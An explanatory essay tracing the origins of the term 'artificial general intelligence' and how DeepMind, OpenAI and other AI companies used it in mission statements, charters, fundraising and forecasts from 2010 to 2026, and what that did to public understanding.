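# How AI companies came to market artificial general intelligence, and what it did to public understanding

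## Where the term AGI came from and what is in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess or translating text. Researchers have never agreed on a precise definition, and they disagree about whether any existing system qualifies. The term spread from a small, rather unfashionable group of researchers in the early 2000s. By 2026, executives at some of the world's richest companies were using it to describe their purpose, their forecasts and, most recently, a product.

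### Why some researchers wanted a new word

The founders of AI wanted to build thinking machines. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, which was based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence. The linguist Emily Bender, a long-standing critic of the field, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the phrase was a marketing term even then. In her reading, McCarthy's group needed a name that would cover a mixed set of problems, appeal to a funder and set the group apart from the neighbouring work on cybernetics.

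Most researchers then set this ambition aside and moved to problems in particular domains. In his online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), which he still updates, the Temple University computer scientist Pei Wang dates this shift to the 1970s and 1980s, when the grand general-purpose projects failed. Researchers solved many of the narrower problems. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, but it could only play chess. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, such projects frustrated researchers who felt that the field had lost sight of broadly capable, humanlike machines. They adopted the new term to return to the original goal.

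By then the original goal had become embarrassing to mention. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran an AI start-up called Webmind in the late 1990s, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that if you spoke of building thinking machines "people thought you were a nutcase". Goertzel called what he wanted "real AI". In *The Webmind AI Engine* (April 2001), he complained that AI researchers worked almost entirely on highly specialised problems, and contrasted this with the idea of a program with general intelligence, self-awareness and autonomy.

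The term could sound like an insult to people who did specialised work. Joanna Bryson, who was in AI research at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, told Scientific American that AGI was "a pejorative". She thought it arbitrarily divided the field into researchers with a serious purpose and everybody else, although narrow projects such as game-playing later helped to advance machine intelligence. Later history gives her some support. According to Wang, the results that large companies began to present as steps towards AGI came from extending deep learning or combining existing AI techniques, and so built on mainstream work.

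### 1997 and 2002

The earliest known use of the phrase was in a paper about war, unrelated to that quarrel. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) for a conference on molecular nanotechnology that year. He argued that self-replicating molecular factories, or a military production system run by advanced AI without people, would let a country arm so fast that its rivals would feel pressure to strike first.

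Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle. He added that they need not copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people. The phrase does not seem to have caught on from his paper. But OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is closer to his definition than to anything the first self-described AGI researchers had in mind.

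Those researchers got the term by a separate route. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI in about 2002, with the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel knew the title would annoy people, since narrow AI is real too, and he was doing some of it himself. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him at Webmind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the name lacked "a certain pizazz", but nobody sent him anything better.

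Accounts differ on who suggested the term. Peter Voss, another contributor to the book, told the interviewer Camille Morhardt that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on it together. Goertzel's two earlier accounts name Legg alone, but in a later interview, the AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he said the suggestion came from either Legg or Voss and that both men may believe they invented it. Some years after the book, Gubrud pointed out that he had used the term first, and Goertzel has never disputed it. Sources also disagree on the book's date. Goertzel gives 2005, Wang 2006 and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* 2007.

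Goertzel chose not to use existing names such as "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term for roughly the same thing. Calling other AI "weak" by contrast seemed needlessly insulting to the makers of a chess program as good as Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a computer that behaves as if it has a mind really does have one. The term AGI doesn't imply that thesis, since a system could do every intellectual task a person can whether or not it is conscious.

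"Human-level AI", a phrase researchers have used for longer than "AGI", also differs in that it describes how capable a system is, while "general" describes the range of things it can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, explained the difference to Musser by comparing the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word in a text), which were barely articulate but general. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". He and the other pioneers expected machines to pass it and go on to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or a machine with a soul.

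"General intelligence" was also already disputed in psychology, where it refers to the g factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a single underlying ability. Others, including the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan, reject the idea, and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Goertzel liked that "AGI" recalled the g factor, but in his post on the term's origin he conceded that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a clear idea what intelligence means.

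### A small movement

Goertzel tried to turn AGI from a book title into a field, and he has been candid about why. He told Muehlhauser that a main goal was to make it easier to attract "a lot of money or volunteer research collaborators" for his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage other people's work. His ally Bruce Klein, a futurist whose chief interest was human immortality, first tried to raise the money directly from investors. When that went badly, Klein decided they should raise the profile of AGI in general and ask for funds afterwards.

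People were promoting AGI long before any large company took an interest. Goertzel and Klein, though, were courting investors and fellow researchers, and on a very small budget. They held a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, which was free to attend and drew about 40 researchers. They covered the costs themselves. Goertzel says this was when he fully realised how many AI researchers were keeping AGI projects quiet to protect their reputations. The first full conference followed in 2008 at the University of Memphis, with over 120 people, according to the blog Grand Text Auto (2008), where the writer described "a small movement" with an extremely ambitious but reasonable aim. The conference became annual, and the group added a journal in 2009 and a society. Goertzel thinks these efforts had a serious effect, but admits that nobody can know how AI would have developed without them.

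The organisers deliberately took no side on how to build AGI, and they also disagreed about what it was. In 2007 Wang and Goertzel wrote that an AGI need not solve every kind of problem, but should have the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". By this definition, generality is the ability to learn. Wang observes that many people today instead take generality to mean that a system can solve all the problems humans can solve, and he traces much of the current argument about language models to this second definition. A machine that can already do most office work but is bad at learning new skills would do well by the second definition and poorly by the first.

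In June 2007 Goertzel (2007), in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, reported that people kept suggesting to him that Google "must be" developing an AGI in-house. He had just visited Google and talked with Peter Norvig, its director of research, and he doubted it. But he could see why people thought so, because Google had money, computers and many AI researchers, and its business leaders had taken to "waxing eloquent about the glorious future" of AI. This is one man's impression of some conversations, but it suggests that people were drawing conclusions about AGI from the way executives talked well before any lab had a chatbot to sell.

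### DeepMind, OpenAI and three kinds of statement

Legg connects the small movement to the industry. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought the company in 2014. DeepMind became famous for AlphaGo, a program that beat leading professionals at the board game Go. It is now called Google DeepMind and builds Google's Gemini models.

OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, now chief executive, and Greg Brockman, now president. It makes ChatGPT and had about a billion users by September 2026, when Thompson interviewed Brockman for *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026).

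People at AI companies have made three different kinds of statements about AGI, and critics who treat them as one tend to make objections that don't apply to the statement they are criticizing.

A goal statement is a public statement that a company is trying to build AGI. Hassabis made one in August 2010, on stage in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to a magazine profile on the website of the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), he hesitated before saying "AGI" as he announced a talk on different approaches to building it. No test of a machine's abilities could show such a statement to be false, but a critic can question whether the speaker means it or whether the aim makes sense. Gopnik, who denies that general intelligence exists, regards AGI as little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

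Timing statements are forecasts that AGI is near, or will come by some date. Such forecasts are much older than today's AI companies. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. In May 2025 The New York Times reported Altman's belief that AGI could arrive within the next few years, and added that some technologists' speculations were "getting ahead of reality". Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* quotes that passage, along with a blunter judgement from Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, that the technology of the day was "not sufficient to get there". The disagreement is over how fast the technology is progressing and whether AGI requires a new idea. Time can settle it if forecasters do not change what they mean by AGI.

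On 3 September 2026, at a press briefing for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, Brockman came as close as anyone at the company had to saying that AGI had been built. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was treating it as one. A week later the AGI Society, which had grown out of the early AGI conferences, responded to Brockman and to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had said that AGI had arrived. Its main complaint, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), was that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Without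 one of those, nobody can check a claim that AGI has been built.

### The two claims

Critics of the labs commonly claim that the companies' talk of AGI has shaped what the public believes about AI, and that it exaggerates what the systems can do. Either claim could be true without the other. A company could mislead people with statements that are accurate word for word, or exaggerate to a public that wasn't listening.

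To support the claim about public belief, a critic has to show what people think and that the labs' words contributed to it. Surveys can establish what people think AGI is and when they expect it, but surveys alone cannot show where those opinions came from. The opinions could have many sources besides the labs. Bender argues that talk of thinking machines draws on what audiences already know from science fiction. Many people have also used a chatbot and can judge for themselves. Wang blames the media and large companies for the common belief that AGI and language models are the same thing. This is plausible, but he offers no data and has spent his career on a rival approach.

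Studies of news coverage can help with the middle step, because most people meet the companies' statements second-hand. For example, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) covered Brockman's remarks on the day of the briefing, but its headline left out the fuzziness. Framing experiments, in which researchers randomly give people different wordings of the same matter and compare the answers, come closest to isolating the effect of a word. They can directly test Mitchell's belief that terms like AGI "do influence how we think about these systems", but they measure reactions to a few sentences on a screen, whereas the claim concerns years of exposure.

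Judging whether the talk about AGI outruns the systems requires a standard to test them against, and choosing that standard is difficult. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI came with the first models to master language, and he and Norvig published an essay to that effect in 2023. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far better from far less reading than today's models need. Goertzel says Astra, which he has used, only does faster what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark. Much of this disagreement is about what the term means. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems, can therefore support or undercut a statement about AGI only relative to a stated definition. Company documents and contracts matter because they record what the labs themselves meant by AGI, and in some cases a great deal of money depends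 on the definition.

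## Company documents, 2010 to 2022: how AGI became a stated mission

DeepMind and OpenAI talked about general AI to investors and insiders some years before they used the term in public documents. DeepMind's researchers were using "artificial general intelligence" in their papers by the end of 2016. OpenAI did not use the term when it announced its founding in 2015, but made it the centre of its mission in 2018.

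### DeepMind: AGI on stage, "learning algorithms" on the website

The August 2010 talk in which Hassabis hesitated over the word was titled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". It was also DeepMind's first public appearance, as a logo in the corner of the opening slide, according to Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*. Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who thought that machines might one day improve themselves so fast that they left humans behind, and who were already familiar with the term AGI.

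Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the conference. Hodson reports that he mainly wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it, and Thiel later contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. So a founder's first public use of "AGI" on behalf of a company was partly an effort to raise money. But Hassabis also used the talk to argue that researchers had tried either to write down the rules of thought or to copy the brain's physical networks, and that both groups were working at the wrong level. He wanted to borrow the brain's general methods, such as learning by replaying experiences during sleep.

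The main source for what he told investors that year is his own recollection. At Stanford in 2026, he recalled a business plan with two steps, "Solve intelligence" and then "Use it to solve everything else", and added that "people were quite confused" (McDowell, 2026). He has also told Fortune that the founders wanted to be the first company to build AGI. His later success may have shaped these recollections, but Hodson gave the same slogan as DeepMind's mission statement in 2019 and wrote that it had not changed since the founding.

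The slogan expresses the ambition of AGI without using the term, which would have put off many of the people DeepMind hoped to hire. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks on purpose to see how people reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers".

DeepMind's public language was much tamer. When Google bought the company in January 2014, for $600 million by Hodson's account and rather less in press reports at the time, DeepMind's website was a single page that described its work as building "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms". A month earlier its researchers had posted the paper that made its name, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). It described a single neural network design that learned seven video games from only the screen image and the score, beating all earlier methods on six of the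 games and a human expert on three. The abstract and introduction give the goal as a single agent able to play as many of the games as possible, and do not mention general intelligence. When a fuller version appeared in Nature in 2015, Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* presented it as the first demonstration of "a general purpose learning agent" of its kind. "General-purpose" meant that the same method worked for many games, though the researchers still trained a separate copy of the network for each one.

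Hodson reported, citing one person familiar with the deal, that DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The contract reportedly gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement. If this account is right, lawyers were drafting terms for who would control AGI while DeepMind's website described the company's work in terms of learning algorithms.

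Hodson's explanation for the difference is that DeepMind believed it had to proceed carefully to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI. Some of its researchers complained about the layers of approval they needed before they could submit a paper. The company did seek publicity for things it had built, and Hodson reports that some insiders thought it overstated how much its algorithms had saved on Google's energy bill. But in these years DeepMind seems to have said less in public about AGI than its founders believed, whereas critics now accuse the labs of claiming more than they believe.

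By December 2016 the term was appearing in research papers. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), co-written by Hassabis, begins its introduction by stating that "artificial general intelligence" requires agents that can learn and remember many different tasks. Neural networks are bad at this because training on a new task tends to erase what they learned from an old one. The researchers identified which connections in the network mattered most for the old task and made those harder to change. They had a program learn ten Atari games in turn and scored it out of ten, with each game worth at most one point, given for playing at human level or better. With ordinary training the total never reached one, but with the new method the program learned several games and remembered how to play them.

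A month later, the abstract of *PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) began "For artificial general intelligence (AGI)" and went straight on to a technical point about many users training one giant network, as though readers already accepted AGI as a sensible aim. Ten years earlier, researchers had been hiding such projects to protect their reputations.

Both papers treat AGI as a research goal for specialists, tied to a particular weakness of neural networks, and neither uses it to make a forecast or sell anything. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also treat generality as a matter of learning, a view close to that of the early AGI researchers, and cite a 2007 paper by Legg and Marcus Hutter for the point. Google DeepMind now uses the term in its marketing, telling visitors to its website that AI, "and ultimately artificial general intelligence (AGI)", could drive one of the greatest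 transformations in history.

### OpenAI before it used the term

OpenAI's founders also had general AI in mind before they mentioned it publicly. In May 2015 Altman asked Elon Musk, his future co-chair, whether it would be good to start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He reasoned that if nobody could stop the technology, someone other than Google should develop it first. In June he proposed a laboratory that would build "the first general AI" and use it to give individuals more power. Both emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and The Verge (2026) lists the June one among the trial exhibits.

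OpenAI's public announcement, on 11 December 2015, does not use the term AGI. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the full text that day on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to advance digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They used the phrase "human-level AI" twice, once to say that nobody could easily predict when it might come within reach. They also wrote that AI systems might in the extreme case "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task". This is close to a textbook definition of AGI, and a reader in 2015 could have understood it without having heard of the AGI movement.

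OpenAI (2015) still hosts the announcement under its original date, but with at least one sentence changed. In Conn's copy, the founders hope for AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording the day after the launch. The sentence on OpenAI's site now ends "as possible". Neither version contains the term "AGI".

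Later company accounts blur when OpenAI adopted its AGI mission. OpenAI (2024) argued for a new corporate structure that December and described its 2015 self as a laboratory "with a vision that AGI might really happen". Altman's email supports this, at least for him. OpenAI's *Our structure* goes further. Its first sentence gives the founding in 2015 and its second states the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, so a reader would naturally assume that the mission also dates from 2015.

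OpenAI was more candid in its December 2024 post, where it admitted that it had "rephrased" its mission in 2019 but maintained that the new words served the same goal. That date is a year late, because the 2018 charter already contained the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The 2015 goal had also included freedom from the need for financial return, whereas the AGI mission does not mention money.

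OpenAI's tax returns changed much more slowly. As a US charity, the non-profit must describe its mission each year to the tax authority, which can use the answer to judge whether it still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, extracted the answers for 2016 to 2024. The filings used "digital intelligence" until 2021, when "general-purpose artificial intelligence" replaced it. "Artificial general intelligence" appeared only in 2024, the same year the language about freedom from financial return was removed. For six years, OpenAI told the public that its mission was about AGI while describing something broader in its filings. It edited the statement in 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2022, so copying the previous year's form doesn't explain the lag.

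### The charter's definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018. The charter is about a page long and contains the term "AGI" 12 times. OpenAI defines AGI there as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which became the best-known definition of the term.

"Highly autonomous systems" are systems that work without a person guiding each step. A program that drafts a contract when a lawyer asks, then waits for the next request, might not qualify even if it writes better contracts than the lawyer. But the charter has no scale of autonomy, so it is unclear how much supervision would disqualify a system.

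OpenAI's wording has also changed. In March 2019, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" in *The OpenAI Mission* instead of "highly autonomous systems". This is a far weaker condition, since a machine that only repeats a fixed routine is automated. The December 2024 post uses the singular, "a highly autonomous system", which requires one system to do all the work and is much closer to what most people mean by "general". The plural lets a company count separate programs, such as one that reads X-rays and another that writes code, if together they cover enough work. Probably nobody at OpenAI intended the difference.

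OpenAI's phrase "outperform humans" is in one way stricter than the usual idea of AGI, because equalling people isn't enough. But OpenAI doesn't specify which people a system must outperform, and a program can write better than most adults and worse than most novelists. OpenAI also doesn't specify what counts as performing better. If a program translates slightly worse than a professional at a thousandth of the price, many customers would say that it had outperformed her, but she would disagree.

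In the phrase "most economically valuable work", "most" has to mean more than half, but the answer can depend on whether one counts hours or pay. Suppose desk work takes up 40% of paid hours and earns 60% of all pay. Software that beat everyone at desk work but could do no physical work would then do most economically valuable work measured by pay, but not by hours. The phrase also leaves out unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children. What counts as valuable work also changes, because once software can do bookkeeping for next to nothing, bookkeeping is no longer very valuable.

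OpenAI's definition has advantages. It avoids disputes over consciousness and over whether general intelligence exists, because it depends only on what the systems do. Economists already measure work and wages. An AGI researcher of the early 2000s would have wanted it to mention learning, but it is a good description of something that would change people's lives, a machine that does most paid work better than they do. The definition causes trouble only when someone has to decide whether AGI has arrived, because the charter contains no test for that and doesn't say who decides.

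### What the mission committed OpenAI to

The sentence that defines AGI commits OpenAI to very little. The company will "attempt" to build AGI, and will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps someone else build it. Further down the page, OpenAI made more specific promises. It undertook to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that would "unduly concentrate power". It also promised, unusually for an organisation in a race, to stop competing with any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it.

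Few companies have offered anything like OpenAI's charter commitment to help a rival that is close to building AGI. The commitment has some substance, but it is hard to see how it could bind OpenAI. The company would judge whether the rival shared its values, and would work out the details "in case-by-case agreements". The charter's example of a typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so OpenAI would have to estimate the probability of an event it has defined loosely, then help a competitor on the basis of that estimate.

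In the charter, OpenAI's mission gave it immediate reasons to build more powerful AI, raise more money and share less, however far away AGI might be. OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating for safety would not be enough on its own, and it expected to need "substantial resources". It also expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less of its research, whereas its 2015 announcement had promised to encourage researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, citing the risk of misuse.

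OpenAI (2024), responding in March to a lawsuit from Musk, wrote that its leaders had realised in early 2017 that AGI would take "billions of dollars per year". Musk left in February 2018, and that December he told them by email: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI chose which emails to publish in its own defence, but Musk's email supports its account on this point.

OpenAI worded its mission differently for Congress. On 18 April 2018, about a week after the press reported on the charter, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, Jack Clark (2018), told the US House of Representatives in written testimony that the company's goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence benefits all of humanity". The charter's mission has "general" where Clark wrote "powerful". Perhaps Clark thought legislators would not know the term "artificial general intelligence"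 or would find it far-fetched, or perhaps he wrote the statement before the charter was final.

### 2019: a reason to invest

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it was moving most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the non-profit. The first sentence of the announcement mentioned AGI. OpenAI argued that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, so it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. It said it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise more capital and still serve its mission.

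OpenAI's solution was a "capped-profit" company. Early investors could receive at most 100 times their original stake, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. A cap that high only makes sense if the returns might be enormous, and OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to its investors and staff. It had about 100 employees and wrote that it was focusing "exclusively" on new technology rather than commercial products. It hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI", and it had declined to say when that would be.

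The charter gained some legal force at the same time. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the new company's duty to the charter came before their own financial stake, and OpenAI printed this in a large purple box at the top of the paperwork. The agreement limited what investors could demand, but it constrained OpenAI less, because the non-profit's board would decide what the charter required and OpenAI reserved the right to update the arrangement "as the world changes".

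The post by Brockman and Sutskever on the same day was for a wider readership, including possible recruits, and both announcements ended by saying that OpenAI was hiring. Brockman and Sutskever compared AGI to "a hyper-effective company", able to do great good or harm, and asked readers to imagine networks of computerised doctors with more clinical experience than any human could gather. They wrote that rapid progress since 2012 made it "reasonable to start taking AGI seriously", though it was hard to know how far away AGI was.

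The documents also shifted between two meanings of AGI. One first defines it as a set of systems that outperform people at most valuable work, then a few lines later, in a passage on the Dartmouth proposal of the 1950s, describes it as "a machine that thinks". A reader interested in the economic effects could easily have come away believing that AGI meant a thinking machine.

By July 2019 OpenAI was using AGI to set the limit of a business deal, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising "any technology short of A.G.I." (Fortune, 2019). OpenAI also dropped its plan to do without products. In its December 2024 post, it recalled that by 2020 it had to show it could earn revenue before AGI in order to raise more money, so it built its first product. It released ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI could do all this without changing its mission, which didn't limit what it could sell before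 reaching AGI.

### How people read the documents at the time

Journalists noticed the change of language at once. On 10 April 2018 The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) contrasted OpenAI's original aim, finding out how AI could best serve humanity, with its mission "going forward", and concluded that the company was "all-in on AGI". The article quoted the charter's definition in full, then explained it as a wish "to make machines smarter than people". Its full headline said the company intended to create "machines with real intelligence". OpenAI's definition was about work and avoided the question of what real intelligence is, but the news coverage reintroduced that question.

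The restructuring drew more suspicion. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), a magazine for people who run charities, called the capped-profit company "chimerical" and asked what the switch meant for "the mission intentions it has wildly flung about". The magazine also referred to "advances in artificial general intelligence" that terrified and delighted futurists, as if AGI were already something people could make advances in.

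In his blog post *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (2020), the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan thought OpenAI's move to a capped-profit structure made sense on the company's own terms. A company that believes AGI could come fairly soon, from a lot of computing power and a few new insights, needs money for hardware and talent, and has to give investors a reason to provide it. He read the profit cap and the non-profit board as attempts to keep the original mission while raising that money. He also said he had expected nothing different from a company with Musk among its first backers.

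Irpan and the Nonprofit Quarterly writer were interpreting the same announcement, and the motive can't be determined from its text. A company that sincerely believed in AGI would have published much the same words as one that had noticed how well the idea raised money, and people in a single company can hold both attitudes at once. Altman's June 2015 email is better evidence because he wrote it before there was a company to promote, but he was writing to a rich man whose support he wanted, just as Hassabis wanted Thiel's when he spoke on stage in front of him.

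The documents are even weaker evidence about the public. They show when each company used the term, and The Next Web's article shows how one journalist interpreted it. But few people read corporate charters, and the readers of such articles left no record of what they believed afterwards.

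## Company statements, 2023 to 2026: from a distant goal to "the AGI era"

In February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI published a post called "Planning for AGI and beyond". The post kept the mission from the 2018 charter but redefined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy or paid work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, questioned this wording in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026): "Which humans? Smarter at what?" The charter's definition is loose too, but it refers to paid work, which economists can study.

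OpenAI wrote in the post that AGI could "elevate humanity" and "give everyone incredible new capabilities". It also warned of serious risks and gave no date. This was still a goal statement, like those of 2018 and 2019. Three and a half years later, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. In between, the company's leaders talked about AGI mostly in interviews, podcasts and social media posts, where they could be vaguer than in a charter and take a remark back a few days later.

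### Forecasts, 2023 to early 2025

Other companies took up the term in 2023 and 2024. Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, showed "sparks" of AGI. Musk founded a rival lab, xAI, to build AGI, which he said might come as soon as 2025 or 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's owner, Meta, committed the company to "building full general intelligence" for its products.

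*AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) collects these statements along with some stories from inside OpenAI. Sutskever led his fellow researchers in campfire chants of "Feel the AGI!", and the head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas", after the Himalayan mountain guides. The chants were not meant to impress customers, so at least some of the staff seem to have meant what they said. But once the sales team adopted the term, it was sales language.

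Aaron Rosenberg, an investor who used to work at DeepMind, recalled in The Guardian's *‘It’s missing something’* (2025) that in 2020 it was "almost blasphemous" to say that AGI was on the horizon. By 2025, he thought there was close to a consensus that the field was on the path to AGI.

In late 2024 Altman told a video podcast by the start-up investor Y Combinator that AGI might come in 2025. Around the same time he guessed that it would arrive "sooner than most people in the world think" and "matter much less". Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* compared this with OpenAI's language of 2023, and its headline is hard to dispute. A forecast is easier to meet when it predicts something smaller, and this less important AGI is not obviously the same one that was supposed to elevate humanity.

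In January 2025, Altman then made three statements about AGI that are hard to reconcile. In an interview that Bloomberg published on 5 January, he called AGI "a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported. He preferred OpenAI's five-level scale, which runs from chatbots to systems that can do the work of a whole organisation, and said you could find people who would call each level AGI. He also wrote that month: "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." By 20 January, rumours were spreading on X that OpenAI had secretly built it, and he denied them: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." In the same post, which Fortune (2025) quoted, he told fans to cut their expectations "100x".

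A claim to know how to build something is stronger than a forecast and weaker than a statement that it already exists, and nobody outside the company can check it. Fortune's report does not show that Altman's own words started the rumours, but the rumours do show that some of OpenAI's keenest followers believed more than the company had told them. Altman was in a weak position to complain about hype, having just written that he knew how to build AGI.

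Executives elsewhere made similar forecasts. Hassabis told reporters that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI. In April 2025 Eric Schmidt, a technology investor and former head of Google, said AGI was three to five years away.

### August 2025: "not a super useful term"

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025. Altman called it a "significant step on the path to AGI", though he said it lacked something important. When an interviewer on the business channel CNBC asked him whether the model brought AGI closer, he replied, "I think it's not a super useful term." According to CNBC's account, which Newsio (2025) republished, he meant that AI was advancing so fast that the concept had become harder to define.

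Within weeks, Goldman reported that AGI talk had gone out of fashion. Schmidt urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI, four months after his own forecast. The AI researcher Andrew Ng and David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, both called AGI "overhyped". Goldman attributed much of the change to GPT-5, a modest improvement that disappointed people who had expected a breakthrough. The timing fits, but GPT-5 can't be the whole explanation, because Altman had already called the term sloppy in January, when he was at his most confident.

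Altman kept predicting when advanced AI would arrive, but without using the term AGI. In September 2025 he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*), a threshold close to OpenAI's 2023 definition of AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he described what OpenAI was trying to build as "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as though the distinction mattered little.

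That autumn OpenAI also set itself targets that did not depend on the term AGI. The Decoder reported that it planned to have an AI system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by early 2028. "Research intern" is also a vague standard, but people who run laboratories have employed interns and could say whether a system was as useful as one. In the same presentation, Altman said the company wanted to build a "personal AGI" that would help people at work and at home, although he had called the term not very useful in August.

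### The substitutes

By then, several other companies had adopted their own phrases. The Verge listed them in December 2025, in an article also available as Digitpatrox's *Even the AI companies are tired of talking about AGI*, and described the change as a rebranding by companies that had all previously bought into AGI.

This is unfair to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already writing about "powerful AI" in October 2024, well before the retreat. He has said that he dislikes the term AGI and has "always thought of it as a marketing term". He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026. His standard is much higher and more specific than the one in OpenAI's charter. But he is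 still predicting when the technology will arrive, and readers who distrust talk of AGI will find his forecasts no easier to believe.

In January 2025 Zuckerberg was still saying that Meta needed to build for general intelligence. By July he wanted "personal superintelligence", which he said would help people reach their goals, be better friends and "grow to become the person you aspire to be". His remarks in an interview that month, quoted in Siegler's *The Endless Rebranding of AI*, leave little doubt that he was building a brand. He called it "a different thing than what the other labs are doing", and said those labs wanted to automate all the economically productive work in society. That is close to the charter's definition of AGI, which Zuckerberg was now using as a reason to be wary of a competitor. His own phrase describes who will have the technology and what they might do with it,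 but it sets no level of ability, so nobody could say whether Meta had achieved it. Siegler also notes that Zuckerberg was rebuilding Meta's AI effort at the time, after setbacks with its Llama models.

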